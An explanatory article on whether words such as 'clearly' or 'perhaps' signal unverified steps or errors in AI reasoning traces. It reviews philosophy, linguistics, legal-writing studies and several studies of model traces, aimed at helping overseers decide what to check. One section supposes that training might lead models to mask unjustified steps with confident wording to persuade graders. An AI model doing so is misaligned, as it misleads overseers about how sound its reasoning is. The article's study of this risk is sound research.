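# Confidence words such as "clearly" and "obviously" as signs of unverified steps in AI reasoning

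## What are confidence words, and why might they mark an unverified step?

Confidence words are words and phrases that show how sure a writer is of a statement. Some express doubt, such as "perhaps", "might" and "I think", while others express certainty, such as "clearly", "obviously" and "definitely". Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use both kinds in their answers and in the reasoning that many of them write out before answering. That reasoning can run to many pages, so anyone checking it needs to know where to look first. Philosophers, mathematicians and lawyers all have versions of an old piece of advice, which is to look wherever the writer calls something obvious, because an argument is most likely to be missing there. They developed this advice for human authors, and it may not apply to language models.

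### Two proofs with the same word in them

Take a whole number n and consider this argument.

> Claim: if 12 divides n², then 144 divides n². Proof: since 12 divides n², clearly 12 divides n. So n = 12k for some whole number k, and n² = 144k².

The first sentence of the proof is false, though the second follows from it. When n is 6, n² is 36, which is divisible by 12, but 6 is not. The claim fails too, because 36 is not divisible by 144. The step is tempting because it holds for primes. For example, if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n. But 12 has 4 as a factor, and 4 divides n² whenever n is even, even if 4 does not divide n. A writer who had stopped to prove the step would probably have found a counterexample within a minute.

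The same word can sit on a step that is perfectly sound.

> Claim: if 9 divides n, then 3 divides n + 6. Proof: since 9 divides n, clearly 3 divides n. Since 3 also divides 6, it divides the sum.

The missing line is n = 9k = 3 × 3k, and hardly any reader wants to see it. In both proofs the writer asserts a step without arguing for it, and the two uses of "clearly" look alike.

Suppose the first proof had tried to show only that if 12 divides n², then 6 divides n. This claim is true, because 2 and 3 are primes that divide n², so each of them divides n. But the writer could still reach this true conclusion through the same false step, by inferring that 12 divides n and therefore that 6 does.

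Anyone who studies AI reasoning therefore has to distinguish several faults. The final answer can be wrong, or a step can be wrong even though the answer is right. A step can also be unverified, meaning that the writer asserts it without the argument, calculation or check that would establish it, but such a step may still be true. Finally, a model can have low confidence in a step. Confidence is a fact about the model rather than the mathematics, so a model could be entirely sure that 12 divides n.

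### Terms

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. A hedge is a confidence word that lowers commitment, and a certainty word is one that raises it. Linguists make finer distinctions. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) distinguish "weakeners" from "strengtheners". Weakeners include approximators ("somewhat", "about"), which make the content of a claim less precise, and plausibility shields ("I think", "I believe"), which lower the speaker's commitment to it. Strengtheners include boosters such as "undoubtedly", which assert certainty, and factive verbs such as "know" and "realize", which presuppose that the claim is true. Phrases that refer to a source, such as "according to Wikipedia" or "I heard", can be either weakeners or strengtheners. "Clearly" and "obviously" are boosters.

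A step is unverified if the text gives no acceptable ground for it. In mathematics, what counts as a ground is fairly clear. Lee's *Some Remarks on Writing Mathematical Proofs* lists six: an axiom, a theorem already proved, a definition, a hypothesis, an earlier step of the same proof, or the rules of logic. Outside mathematics, the list would have to include things like a source, a measurement or a test run of some code. If the argument needs the missing piece, leaving it out is itself an error of omission.

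Lee says a proof may be better without a reason that readers would find obvious. But a writer who finds a step too tedious to work through must still do so before deciding whether to print the details. When a step is given without a reason, the reader cannot tell whether the writer worked through it. The same is true of a model's reasoning, since a model can compute some things without writing them down.

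Research on this subject often uses two measures. The first is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose the score is the number of certainty words in a step. Two unverified steps contain 3 and 1 of them, and three verified steps contain 2, 0 and 0. The unverified step with 3 ranks above all three verified steps, and the one with 1 ranks above two of them. Five of the six pairs are therefore ranked correctly, for an AUROC of 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

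A rare word can be a useful sign of an unverified step where it occurs and still be a poor detector overall, as measured by AUROC. If "clearly" appears in ten of 100 unverified steps and one of 100 verified steps, a reader who checks only the eleven marked steps will find that ten are unverified. Yet the AUROC is only about 0.55, because most pairs of an unverified and a verified step tie, with the word appearing in neither.

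The other measure is calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the speaker is right. A model that gives ten answers as "90 per cent sure" and gets nine right is well calibrated at that level. If it gets only six right, it is overconfident. A model can be well calibrated without being able to tell its good answers from its bad ones. If it attaches "90 per cent sure" to every answer and is right nine times in ten, it is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence has an AUROC of 0.5. Some researchers compare the wording with the model's internal confidence instead of with the truth, and call a good match faithful calibration. They estimate internal confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to its next words, from the numerical states inside its network, or from how often it gives the same answer when they repeat the question.

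### Dennett's "surely" test

In *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett advises readers to search argumentative essays for the word "surely" and check every occurrence. The Dish's blog post *To Be Sure* quotes the passage. Dennett reasons that a writer who was certain all readers would accept a claim wouldn't need to mention it. "Surely" therefore appears at the edge of what the writer is sure of and hopes readers will be sure of too. The writer has to decide whether to argue for the claim or offer evidence and, because life is short, merely asserts it and counts on readers to agree. A false claim can pass as a truism this way because no one, including the writer, has examined it.

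Dennett says "surely" marks a weak point "Not always, not even most of the time, but often", so the typical "surely" may be harmless. Checking the marked claims can still be useful if they are weak more often than unmarked ones. If, to invent some figures, one in four marked claims were weak and one in twenty unmarked claims were, a reader would find five times as many weak claims per check by checking the marked ones. Dennett gives no count to show whether the rates differ.

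In *Seven tools for thinking #3*, the education writer David Didau (2016) searched his own latest book for "surely" and found two kinds of use. One was rhetorical, a jab at an exam system that let him coach a barely literate child to a pass. The other accompanied a claim that teachers should separate praise from feedback. On rereading, he decided that his case for that claim, his own explanation plus a quotation from an authority, was not iron-clad. He is also suspicious of "obviously", "clearly" and "it's a fact that". The two passages, which Didau chose himself, illustrate Dennett's point, including that some uses are harmless, but they don't measure how often it holds.

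### Why say that a clear thing is clear?

Dennett's remark that nobody needs to mention what everyone accepts has a counterpart in linguistics, which Barker and Taranto named the paradox of asserting clarity in 2003. Barker's *Clarity and the Grammar of Skepticism* (2009) illustrates it with two photographs, one of a woman in ordinary clothes, labelled "Nawal", and one of a woman in a white coat with a stethoscope, labelled "Abby". "It is clear that Nawal is a doctor" is false, even if the speaker privately knows that she is one, because clarity requires evidence that everyone in the conversation can see. "It is clear that Abby is a doctor" may well be true. But if it is, the listener can draw the same conclusion from the same evidence, and so seems to learn nothing from the sentence.

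Barker and Taranto first proposed that a speaker who says "It is clear that Abby is a doctor" conveys that both speaker and listener believe she is one. Barker later found this too strong. Two devout people looking at the intricate eye of an octopus may both firmly believe that God exists, but the octopus still would not make this clear, because the evidence has to justify the conclusion.

On the later account, "clear" works like "tall". Suppose a newcomer asks what counts as tall in this town, and someone points across the room and says "Bill is tall". The newcomer can already see Bill's height, so they learn where the local cut-off lies. A speaker who says "it is clear that Abby is a doctor" likewise sets a cut-off for how much evidence is enough for present purposes. Evidence about the world never quite reaches certainty, and Barker describes the assertion as an invitation to take the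 last small leap together.

On this account, speakers have most use for "clear" in borderline cases. It would be odd to say "it is clear that Abby is wearing a stethoscope", because that is too clear to need saying. Clarity also does not guarantee truth. A speaker can coherently say "it is clear that she is a doctor, though she might not be", but not "we know that she is a doctor, though she might not be".

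Barker's example from arithmetic shows that a claim can be clear without being proved. Quick random tests can check whether a number is prime. A prime passes every round, and a number that is not prime passes each round with a chance of at most one half. The number 21 passes if the tester picks 8, passes again with 13, and fails with 2. The number 1,000,003 keeps passing. After one or two rounds, nobody would call it clear that the number is prime. After a hundred, most people would, and cryptographers would use it, even though nobody has proved it. How many rounds it takes to become clear depends on how much is at stake.

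Other linguists think that this misses the ordinary, harmless use. Crone's *Asserting Clarity & Managing Awareness* reports an objection from Bronnikov, which uses the step in the second proof above: take a number divisible by 9; it is clear that it is divisible by 3. The inference holds under any standard of evidence, so the speaker cannot be setting a standard, yet the sentence is natural. In Bronnikov's view, the listener is able to make the inference but may not have done so, and the speaker invites them to. Crone prefers to say that the speaker draws attention to something the listener had overlooked, as when a friend outside a bakery says "it is clear there is a wait" to someone who has not noticed the queue. Crone also notes that journalists often write "it is clear that" about things clear to experts but not yet to the reader, and then supply the evidence.

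The semantics of "clearly" alone therefore doesn't settle whether the word marks an unverified step. If Barker is right about why people say "clearly", it should appear mostly on claims whose support is good but incomplete. Bronnikov and Crone's work suggests it should instead appear on easy steps that a reader might miss, and most of those steps will be true.

### What mathematicians tell each other

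Mathematicians mostly favor the suspicious reading, at least when they give advice. In *Practical Suggestions for Mathematical Writing*, Poonen (2026) says that people who write "clear" have usually failed to find a good explanation, sometimes because the statement is wrong. If a statement really is clear, there is usually no need to say so, and either way it is better to give a brief reason. Poonen's "usually" is stronger than Dennett's "often", but it applies to missing explanations; for false statements, Poonen says only "sometimes".

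Folklore about these words is blunter. *A Dictionary For Reading Proofs* (2013), a post on the blog Gödel's Lost Letter and P=NP, reprints joke definitions by the mathematician Eduardo Tengan, in which "clearly" means that the author does not want to write down the in-between steps. In the comments, Russell Impagliazzo defines it as "This is where the mistake is". Another reader tells students to take "clearly" and "obviously" as synonyms for "probably false". A third passes on David Preiss's method for quickly finding the error in a proof you doubt, which is to search for "clearly" and "it is easy to see that". The prior doubt matters because every "clearly" in a sound proof is a false alarm, but even a mediocre clue helps locate an error in a proof known to contain one.

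What a reader can infer from "obvious" can depend on the writer and the circumstances. A commenter on the same post quotes a humorous story from 1950s Princeton, where people distinguished four senses of the word, each named after a mathematician. In Beckenbach's sense, the statement is true and you see it at once; in Chevalley's, it is true but takes you weeks to see; in Bochner's, it is false and takes you weeks to see; and in Lefschetz's, it is false and you see that at once. A reader therefore had to know who was calling a statement obvious to judge whether it was true. The post also recalls that Évariste Galois wrote "it is easy to see that" near the top of his last letter, in haste, the night before the duel that killed him.

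### Intensifiers in court

Guides to legal writing have long warned against "clearly" and "obviously", and a piece on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) compares such an adverb to a promise to demonstrate the point. Lawyers, unlike mathematicians, also have data on these words. In 2008 the law professor Lance Long and the statistician William Christensen published a study of whether appellate briefs full of them tend to lose. According to *Don't Write Like a Loser!* (Salmon, 2018), they looked at civil cases from Utah and at 400 randomly selected state and federal appeals.

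Long and Christensen (2013) report in *When Justices (Subconsciously) Attack* that frequent intensifiers in a brief, particularly the appellant's, were associated with a statistically significant increase in losses. Unexpectedly, when the court's own opinion also used many intensifiers, appellants who used many of them won more often. This exception counts against the simple explanation that judges punish the style. They conclude that the link is probably not causal and suggest other explanations, including that overuse accompanies other bad writing habits, or that lawyers use such words to shore up difficult arguments.

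They favour the idea that writers use these words more when their arguments are weak, and call it "argumentative threat". To illustrate it, they counted twelve intensifiers, including "very", "clearly", "undoubtedly" and "wholly", in 526 opinions from 266 US Supreme Court cases, leaving out legal terms of art such as "clearly erroneous". Majority opinions averaged 0.82 intensifiers per 1,000 words and dissents 1.19, and all nine justices used more when dissenting. Chief Justice John Roberts had complained about briefs in which everything is "clearly" so, saying "if it was an easy case, we wouldn't have it", though he was a heavy user of intensifiers himself.

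This is weaker evidence of unverified steps than legal-writing teachers tend to suppose. A dissent's argument may be sound even though it lost the vote, and neither study checked whether the particular sentences containing "clearly" lacked support. The effect is also small on a single page. Dissents contain one more intensifier than majority opinions in about 2,700 words, and even the justices who used intensifiers most wrote some opinions with none. Owens and Wedeking, whom Long and Christensen dispute, interpreted the same vocabulary in the opposite way. They used words such as "absolutely" and "clearly" to measure a writer's confidence, and ranked Justice Antonin Scalia the clearest writer on the Court. Long and Christensen see Scalia's intensifiers as a sign of strain.

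### Three hypotheses about models

That dispute reappears when the writer is a language model, with a further possibility that hardly arises for a judge.

A model may write "clearly" when its internal confidence in a step is high and "perhaps" when it is low. If so, steps with certainty words should be right more often than plain ones, and hedged steps less often. The wording should also change when internal confidence changes, for example when researchers make the same problem harder. Many of the "clearly" steps might still be unverified, but most would be correct, like the step from 9 to 3, and an overseer looking for errors should check other steps first.

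Another hypothesis is that models use certainty words where they have no argument to give, as Dennett and Poonen suspect people do. Training could produce this pattern without any intention to deceive, if it rewards text that graders find convincing and a confident tone sways them. The hypothesis predicts that steps marked "clearly" lack justification more often than equally difficult steps without the word. It also predicts that the model, when made to write out the missing argument, should fail more often on the marked steps than on the unmarked ones, which would be stronger evidence.

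Models may also use confidence words simply because they copy the style of human text. Zhou and colleagues found some evidence for this. They put fifty expressions of certainty or uncertainty into trivia prompts, and GPT-3 answered correctly 47 per cent of the time after expressions of uncertainty and 40 per cent after expressions of certainty. In a popular training dataset, they found expressions of uncertainty mostly alongside answers on question-and-answer websites and expressions of certainty alongside questions, which suggests that the models were imitating how people use the words. The experiment is limited evidence here because the researchers, not the models, chose the phrases, and the newest model they tested was GPT-4. If copying fully explains the use of "clearly", the word should be common in a textbook-style proof and rare in a chat about the same theorem. An instruction to write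 plainly should remove it without changing accuracy, and within one genre it should have no link to whether a step is right or justified.

That last prediction needs a qualification. If mathematicians write "clearly" over steps they could not explain, a model that imitates them may use the word for the same kinds of step, and copying would then look just like covering gaps. The hypotheses can also be true of different words. Hedges in a model's trace tend to accompany wrong answers, as honest reporting would predict, but "clearly" in the same trace could be pure mannerism. To separate copying from gap-covering, a researcher would need steps on which people and models differ in what they find hard. If the model is copying, "clearly" should appear in a long check of routine cases, which a person would skip and a model completes without error. A step that people find trivial but the model keeps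 getting wrong should be marked "clearly" only if the word covers a gap.

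## Do hedging words predict wrong answers?

Traces with more hedges end in wrong answers more often, but the link is weak in most of the data. Most hedged traces still reach the right answer, at least on questions that the model usually gets right. The absence of hedges is more informative. In one large test, models were right 96 per cent of the time when their reasoning contained no hedges. But models both hedge more and make more errors on hard questions, so hedges may be a better sign of a hard question than of a fault in the reasoning.

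### Hedges in long traces

Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2025), in *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains*, collected traces from two models of early 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on two sets of test questions. The models solved about 70 per cent of the 4,428 mathematics problems in Omni-MATH. They got about 9 per cent right on the 2,088 open-ended questions the study used from Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test that covers many subjects.

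For each trace, the researchers calculated a hedging rate, the share of sentences containing at least one expression from a fixed list, such as "might", "perhaps" or "probably". They then correlated this rate with whether the answer was right. A negative correlation means that traces with more hedging tended to have wrong answers more often. On Omni-MATH, the correlation was −0.24 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.14 for Claude. On Humanity's Last Exam, it was −0.10 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.04 for Claude, and the Claude figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Even in the strongest of the four cases, the hedging rate accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in correctness.

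Vanhoyweghen and colleagues also looked at individual words, without deciding in advance which ones expressed doubt. For every word that appeared in at least 300 traces from each model on each benchmark, they divided the accuracy of the traces containing it by the overall accuracy. This ratio averaged 0.67 for "guess", 0.70 for "stuck" and 0.72 for "hard", but it varied widely. DeepSeek-R1 solved 72.5 per cent of Omni-MATH overall but only about 30 per cent of the problems on which it wrote "guess", while Claude's accuracy fell from 69 to about 55 per cent.

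Some of the 25 words most strongly linked to errors have nothing to do with doubt, such as "four", "per", "called", "positions" and "combination". The last two may be common in counting problems, and discrete mathematics was the area of Omni-MATH where both models did worst. No word, including certainty words, was reliably linked to right answers.

The words still work as a crude filter. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues tried a rule that calls an answer wrong if its trace contains any of the five words most strongly linked to errors, and right otherwise. They scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for chance and −1 for predictions that are always wrong:

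(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP is the number of wrong answers that the rule flags, TN the right answers it passes, FP the right answers it flags and FN the wrong answers it passes. The Omni-MATH test set contained 517 wrong and 517 right answers. The rule flagged 317 of the wrong ones and 160 of the right ones, which gives

(317 × 357 − 160 × 200) / √(477 × 517 × 517 × 557) = 0.305.

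On Humanity's Last Exam the rule scored 0.215. If 300 of 1,000 answers were wrong, the rule would flag about 400 answers at the rates behind the 0.305 score. Of those, 46 per cent would be wrong, compared with 19 per cent of the rest. Someone who read only the traces for the flagged answers, two-fifths of the total, would find about three-fifths of the errors.

The models' self-reported confidence did far worse, scoring 0.065 on Omni-MATH and 0.085 on Humanity's Last Exam, but the comparison favoured the words. The researchers turned each stated confidence into a random prediction, so an answer given with 90 per cent confidence had a 90 per cent chance of being predicted right. The models nearly always claimed high confidence, so nearly all their answers were predicted to be right. Only one of 140 answers from Humanity's Last Exam was predicted to be wrong, and the score of 0.085 rests on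 that one answer. A cut-off suited to each model, such as flagging everything below 95 per cent, would have been a fairer comparison. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues also don't describe using a separate set of questions to choose the five words, so the rule may do worse on new questions.

### Traces with no hedges at all

A model can express doubt and then settle it by checking. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026) tried to measure both the doubt and the checking in *SELFDOUBT*, using separate word lists for each model because models differ in how they express doubt.

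To build the lists, the researchers first asked four language models, five times each, for words people use when they are uncertain and words they use when testing an answer. They kept the words that most models gave most of the time, and narrowed these down to ten of each kind. The hedges included "possibly", "maybe" and "perhaps", and the checking words included "check", "recheck" and "prove". The researchers then took 90 traces from the model they wanted to study, without knowing which answers were right, and extracted every phrase of one to three words that occurred in at least nine of them. They used an embedding model, which represents the meaning of a phrase as a list of numbers, to measure how close each phrase was to the two groups of starting words. They added phrases clearly closer to the hedges to the studied model's hedge list, added those clearly closer to the checking words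 to its checking list, and discarded the rest. They decided how close a phrase had to be by inspecting the results for each model, so the method still involves some human judgement.

The score for a trace is the number of hedges divided by the number of checking words plus one. The added one avoids division by zero. Consider this short trace:

> Maybe the tickets cost £24. Let me check. Four tickets at £7 come to £28. So perhaps it is £28. To verify, 7 + 7 + 7 + 7 = 28.

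It contains two hedges ("maybe" and "perhaps") and two checking words ("check" and "verify"), so its score is 2 / (2 + 1), or about 0.67. A higher score means more unresolved doubt. Without the phrases "Let me check" and "To verify", the score would rise to 2, although the arithmetic in the trace would be the same. A trace with no hedges scores 0, the best possible score, whether or not it contains any checks. The false proof in the previous section, with its "clearly 12 divides n", would therefore score 0.

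Pandey and colleagues tested seven models on three benchmarks of reasoning puzzles, graduate-level science questions and exam questions. Of the 5,455 traces, 25.4 per cent contained no hedges, and 96.1 per cent of those led to the right answer. The models' overall accuracy was about 80 per cent, which implies they were right about three-quarters of the time when they hedged. An overseer could therefore give hedge-free traces lower priority for review, but would be wrong to assume that a hedged answer is probably false.

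The results varied a great deal between models:

| Model | Text available | Share of traces with no hedges | Accuracy of those traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Full trace | 4.3% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | Full trace | 9.7% | 96.1% |
| GPT OSS 20B | Full trace | 30.2% | 96.1% |
| GPT OSS 120B | Full trace | 25.7% | 96.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Summary | 53.3% | 98.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Summary | 50.9% | 94.8% |
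| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Summary | 0.9% | 57.1% |

Gemini is the exception, but it produced only seven hedge-free traces, four with right answers, and seven is too few to show much. Claude and Grok supplied 60 per cent of the hedge-free traces. For these two models and Gemini, the researchers could see only the provider's summary of the reasoning, so a missing "maybe" may reflect how the provider summarises rather than how the model reasoned.

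Pandey and colleagues also give a "corrected" accuracy of 99.4 per cent for hedge-free traces. One person re-examined the 54 answers that the benchmarks had marked wrong and attributed 30 to grading problems, such as faulty answer keys, and 16 to ambiguous questions, which left eight real errors. But the person did not re-examine the 1,330 answers marked right, and faulty keys could also have caused wrong answers to be marked right. The raw figure of 96.1 per cent is safer to use because re-examining only the apparent errors can raise the accuracy but not lower it.

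When used to rank all the traces, the ratio had an average AUROC of 0.75. The models' stated confidence did about equally well, which supports the suspicion that the coin flip had made stated confidence look worse than it is. Combined, the two reached 0.79, compared with 0.74 for semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it is asked the same question many times (ten in this case). Among traces with at least one hedge, the ratio's AUROC fell to 0.70, so some of its success came from separating traces with hedges from those without.

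Pandey and colleagues describe all the tasks as multiple-choice, but a few of the puzzles ask for a short written answer, such as a sorted list of words. They did not test long proofs, essays or code, where an answer can be wrong in many more ways. On a multiple-choice question, a model can pick the right option after a wrong step, and that trace would still count as a success.

### Longer traces and the word "wait"

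Longer traces have more room for hedges, so a count of hedges may partly measure length. In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models built on the Qwen2.5 family on ten datasets. Longer traces were more often wrong, and length alone predicted errors fairly well, about as well as the models' stated confidence did. Length was a much weaker predictor for the original Qwen models, before developers trained them to reason at length.

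Devic and colleagues attribute much of this to "forking tokens", such as "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps". A token is a word or piece of a word, and a language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token. Entropy measures how spread out these probabilities are. It is low when one token has a probability of 99 per cent and high when twenty tokens have 5 per cent each. Forking tokens tend to appear where entropy is high.

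For one model, OpenThinker2-32B, the researchers counted how often the 50 tokens with the highest entropy appeared in each trace. This count had an average AUROC of 0.74, against 0.73 for trace length, and the two measures typically had a correlation above 0.8 across datasets. Counting only the best single word for each dataset gave 0.72, and that word was "maybe" on seven of the ten datasets. The researchers chose these words after seeing the results, which inflates the score compared with a word chosen in advance.

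This overlap has less effect on Vanhoyweghen and colleagues' hedging rate, which is a share of sentences and so does not rise merely because a trace is long. It affects their five-word rule more, because a longer trace has more chances to include a word such as "stuck". In their tests, accuracy fell with length on Omni-MATH but not on Humanity's Last Exam, and adding length did not usefully improve their word-based predictions. Devic and colleagues agree that length may be a poor guide to accuracy where models rarely succeed.

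"Wait" also differs from an ordinary hedge because it often comes just before a model reconsiders a step, and sometimes the model then corrects an error. A trace with many "wait"s may therefore be less reliable than the average trace but more reliable than it would have been without them. Devic and colleagues prefer to see such words as places where the text could have gone another way, and warn against treating them as a model's description of its own doubt.

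Other researchers use hesitation to decide when a model needs help. In *TrigReason* (2026), Zhao, Peng and colleagues let a small model write most of the reasoning and call in a larger one at certain points. For example, the larger model writes the next step after three steps in a row contain words or phrases such as "wait", "hmm", "maybe" or "I'm not entirely sure". In tests on 30 problems from a high-school mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each, this rule applied to 4.7 per cent of steps and raised accuracy from 23.3 to 29.6 per cent, or about 30 more correct attempts out of 480.

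That is a useful gain for so few interventions, but it does not show that the hesitation words marked the right steps. The extra help was compared only with no extra help, and help from the larger model at the same number of randomly chosen steps might also have raised accuracy. In both conditions, the larger model also wrote the first 20 steps and replaced any step in which the small model had assigned very high probabilities to nearly all of its tokens.

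That last rule exists because small models can make errors without using words of hesitation. Zhao and colleagues found 93 traces with clear errors, and 88 of them contained at least one step of this highly confident kind. But 38 per cent of all steps were that confident, so most long traces would contain one anyway. Still, a monitor that checked only for words like "hmm" would miss any error the small model made without them.

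### What word lists misread

All of these methods depend on matching words, and the same word can serve different purposes. A study of classroom talk gives an example. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) had four models label teachers' remarks in mathematics lessons, for instance as restating a student's answer or pressing for a reason, and write a short explanation of each label. These explanations justify labels and are not reasoning traces, and the models were classifying talk about mathematics rather than solving problems.

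Across 30,300 labels, the explanations of wrong labels had a higher density of tentative words such as "might" and "could" than those of right ones. A classifier trained on the explanations also predicted which labels were right, with an F1 score of 0.83. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses. But the classifier used every word except very common ones, and many of the useful words were specific to the task. For example, "verbatim" was a good sign that a model had correctly identified a remark as restating.

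Ahtisham and colleagues illustrate how hedging reveals a mistake by quoting a model's explanation of a wrong label. In it, the teacher rephrases a student's point about a floating object, whose measurement "might not be the whole volume". The "might" is about the floating object and does not show that the model doubted its label. A program that counts "might" would still treat it as a hedge.

Chen (2026), in *When Certainty Is an Artifact*, looked for such mistakes in interviews with the investor Ray Dalio. A word list had marked 547 of Dalio's sentences as emphatic or certain. A language model that read each sentence as a whole classified 223 of them (41 per cent) differently, most of them as hedged. The list counted Dalio's claim to be "never absolutely totally confident" as certain because it contains "never" and "absolutely". In another sentence, "a certain body" means a particular body,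 and in a third, "sort of" weakens "clear". The language model can also misclassify sentences, so 41 per cent is a rate of disagreement rather than a proven error rate, but the examples leave little doubt that the list was wrong in many cases.

Chen's main statistical result needs more caution. With the word list, Dalio's negative and emphatic words rose and fell together from month to month, with a correlation of 0.85. With the language model's classifications, the correlation was 0.21. Chen's explanation is that the word list ignores context. But the formula for the word scores divides each month's total count by the average length of an interview, so a month with five interviews scores about five times as high in every category as a month with one. That alone would make the categories rise and fall together. The language-model scores are percentages, so they do not have this problem. Researchers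 who count "maybe" in traces of very different lengths face a similar difficulty.

Word lists may not misclassify words in AI traces as often as they do in Dalio, but mathematical writing contains many words they could misclassify. The hedge list of Vanhoyweghen and colleagues includes "may", "likely" and "should". But "we may assume that a is less than b" is a standard simplification, "equally likely" is a term in probability, and "the angles should add up to 180 degrees" can introduce a check. Words that sound sure have the same problem. "Certain" was among the words linked to errors in their data, with a relative accuracy of 0.85, but it may often have meant "particular", as in "a certain number of moves".

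Such misreadings add noise that makes a real link look weaker if they are spread evenly across problems, but they can create a false link if they are more common in some kinds of problem. For example, "equally likely" would appear to predict errors if a model were bad at probability. The lists that Pandey and colleagues built for each model help with unfamiliar phrasing, but they don't show whether a "maybe" applies to the final answer or to an idea the model later rejected.

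### Hard questions produce both hedges and errors

The most serious alternative explanation is difficulty. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. It gets 90 per cent of the easy ones right and hedges on 10 per cent of them. It gets 30 per cent of the hard ones right and hedges on 60 per cent of them. Suppose too that, within each group, hedged and unhedged answers are equally accurate:

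| | Hedged answers | Right | Unhedged answers | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 10 | 9 | 90 | 81 |
| Hard questions | 60 | 18 | 40 | 12 |
| All questions | 70 | 27 (39%) | 130 | 93 (72%) |

Overall, hedged answers are right 39 per cent of the time and unhedged ones 72 per cent. Used as a sign of error, hedging would have an AUROC of 0.66. But the hedge would add no information for anyone who already knew whether a question was easy or hard.

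Models hedge more on harder material. In Vanhoyweghen and colleagues' data, the median trace had hedges in about 10 per cent of its sentences on Omni-MATH and about 20 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam. They calculated the correlations between hedging and accuracy within each benchmark, so this gap cannot explain them. But questions within a benchmark also vary in difficulty. DeepSeek-R1 solved 82 per cent of the problems in Omni-MATH's easiest tier and 67 per cent in its hardest. The researchers acknowledge that the uncertainty words they studied may simply be more common on hard problems.

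Devic and colleagues made the most direct attempt to control for difficulty. They took 10,000 mathematics problems that another model, GPT-4o, had sorted by difficulty, and looked at each level separately. Trace length and stated confidence both still predicted errors better than chance, which suggests that difficulty does not fully explain why those two measures predict errors. However, the test did not cover hedges, and two problems that GPT-4o puts at the same level may not be equally hard for the model solving them.

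A stronger test would compare hedging across several traces on the same question, but none of these five studies of AI text reports one. Some came close. Pandey and colleagues drew ten samples per question for semantic entropy, but calculated their own ratio from one trace. Ahtisham and colleagues had several models label the same remarks, but pooled the explanations. Zhao and colleagues held difficulty fixed by running their system on the same 30 problems with and without the hesitation rule, but they measured the value of extra help and did not compare hesitant traces with confident ones.

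Even if hedges reveal only that a question was hard, they can help an overseer who has 1,000 answers and time to check 100, because most of the errors are in answers to hard questions. In that case, though, the overseer could not rely on hedges to choose between two answers to the same question. Nor could they assume that the error is in the sentence that contains "perhaps", since these studies relate the words to the final answer or label, not to the correctness of the particular step.

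A simple experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers could choose questions that a model gets right about half the time, collect twenty traces for each, and compare the right and wrong traces question by question. If the wrong traces contained more hedges, the difficulty of the question could not be the reason, because each comparison would involve the same question. The researchers would need to compare traces of similar length, since longer traces have more room for hedges, and read enough of the hedges in context to know what they referred to.

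## Do certainty words mark unverified steps?

Nobody knows yet, because no published study appears to have labelled the steps of AI reasoning as justified or unjustified and compared those marked "clearly", "obviously", "trivially" or "it is easy to see" with the rest. Research on AI proofs shows that models skip hard parts of an argument, sometimes while still reaching the right answer. But most of the published examples contain none of these words, so a search for "clearly" would have missed them.

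Writers tend to put "clearly" on steps they do not intend to argue for, so marked steps probably lack an argument more often than other steps do. That would not help an overseer much if any reader could supply all the missing arguments, but it would help if the word marked gaps, meaning unverified steps whose missing argument is long, difficult or impossible to find.

### What a modest link would be worth

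Suppose a trace has 100 steps, of which 10 are gaps. The model writes "clearly" in 20 steps, and 4 of those are gaps.

| | Gaps | Other steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With "clearly" | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Without "clearly" | 6 | 74 | 80 |
| All steps | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Of the steps marked with the word, 20 per cent are gaps (the word's precision), compared with 10 per cent of all steps. An overseer with time to check 20 steps would find four gaps by checking the marked ones and two, on average, by checking 20 at random. Checking only the marked steps would miss six of the ten gaps, because those six carry no marker. As a way of ranking steps, the word has an AUROC of only 0.61.

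How much this helps depends on what the overseer needs. One gap makes a proof incomplete, so an overseer deciding whether to send it back has to find only one. If they check the marked steps in random order, they will reach the first gap after about four checks on average, compared with about nine if they pick at random from all 100 steps. An overseer who wants to repair every gap gains almost nothing. If they start with the marked steps, they will reach the last gap after about 89 checks on average, compared with 92 in random order, and they still have to check all 100 steps to know that no gaps remain.

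One trace like this would also be weak evidence of the link. If "clearly" were unrelated to gaps, 20 marked steps would still include four or more of the ten gaps about one time in nine. With the same proportions in 500 steps, chance would produce a pattern this strong less than one time in a thousand, if the steps are independent.

### Right answers that rest on gaps

Most available data link words to whether the final answer is correct. In the traces that Vanhoyweghen and colleagues collected, no certainty word was reliably linked to correct answers, and none was among the 25 words most strongly linked to errors.

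Data about final answers can't show whether "clearly" marks unverified steps. Suppose a model writes "clearly" once in each of 100 traces, always at an unverified step, and 90 of those traces reach the right answer because the marked claim happens to be true. If traces without the word are also right 90 per cent of the time, "clearly" will have no link to accuracy even though it marks an unverified step every time. "Clearly" might also be more common in traces with wrong answers only because models use it more in long proofs of hard results, even if the errors are always in other sentences.

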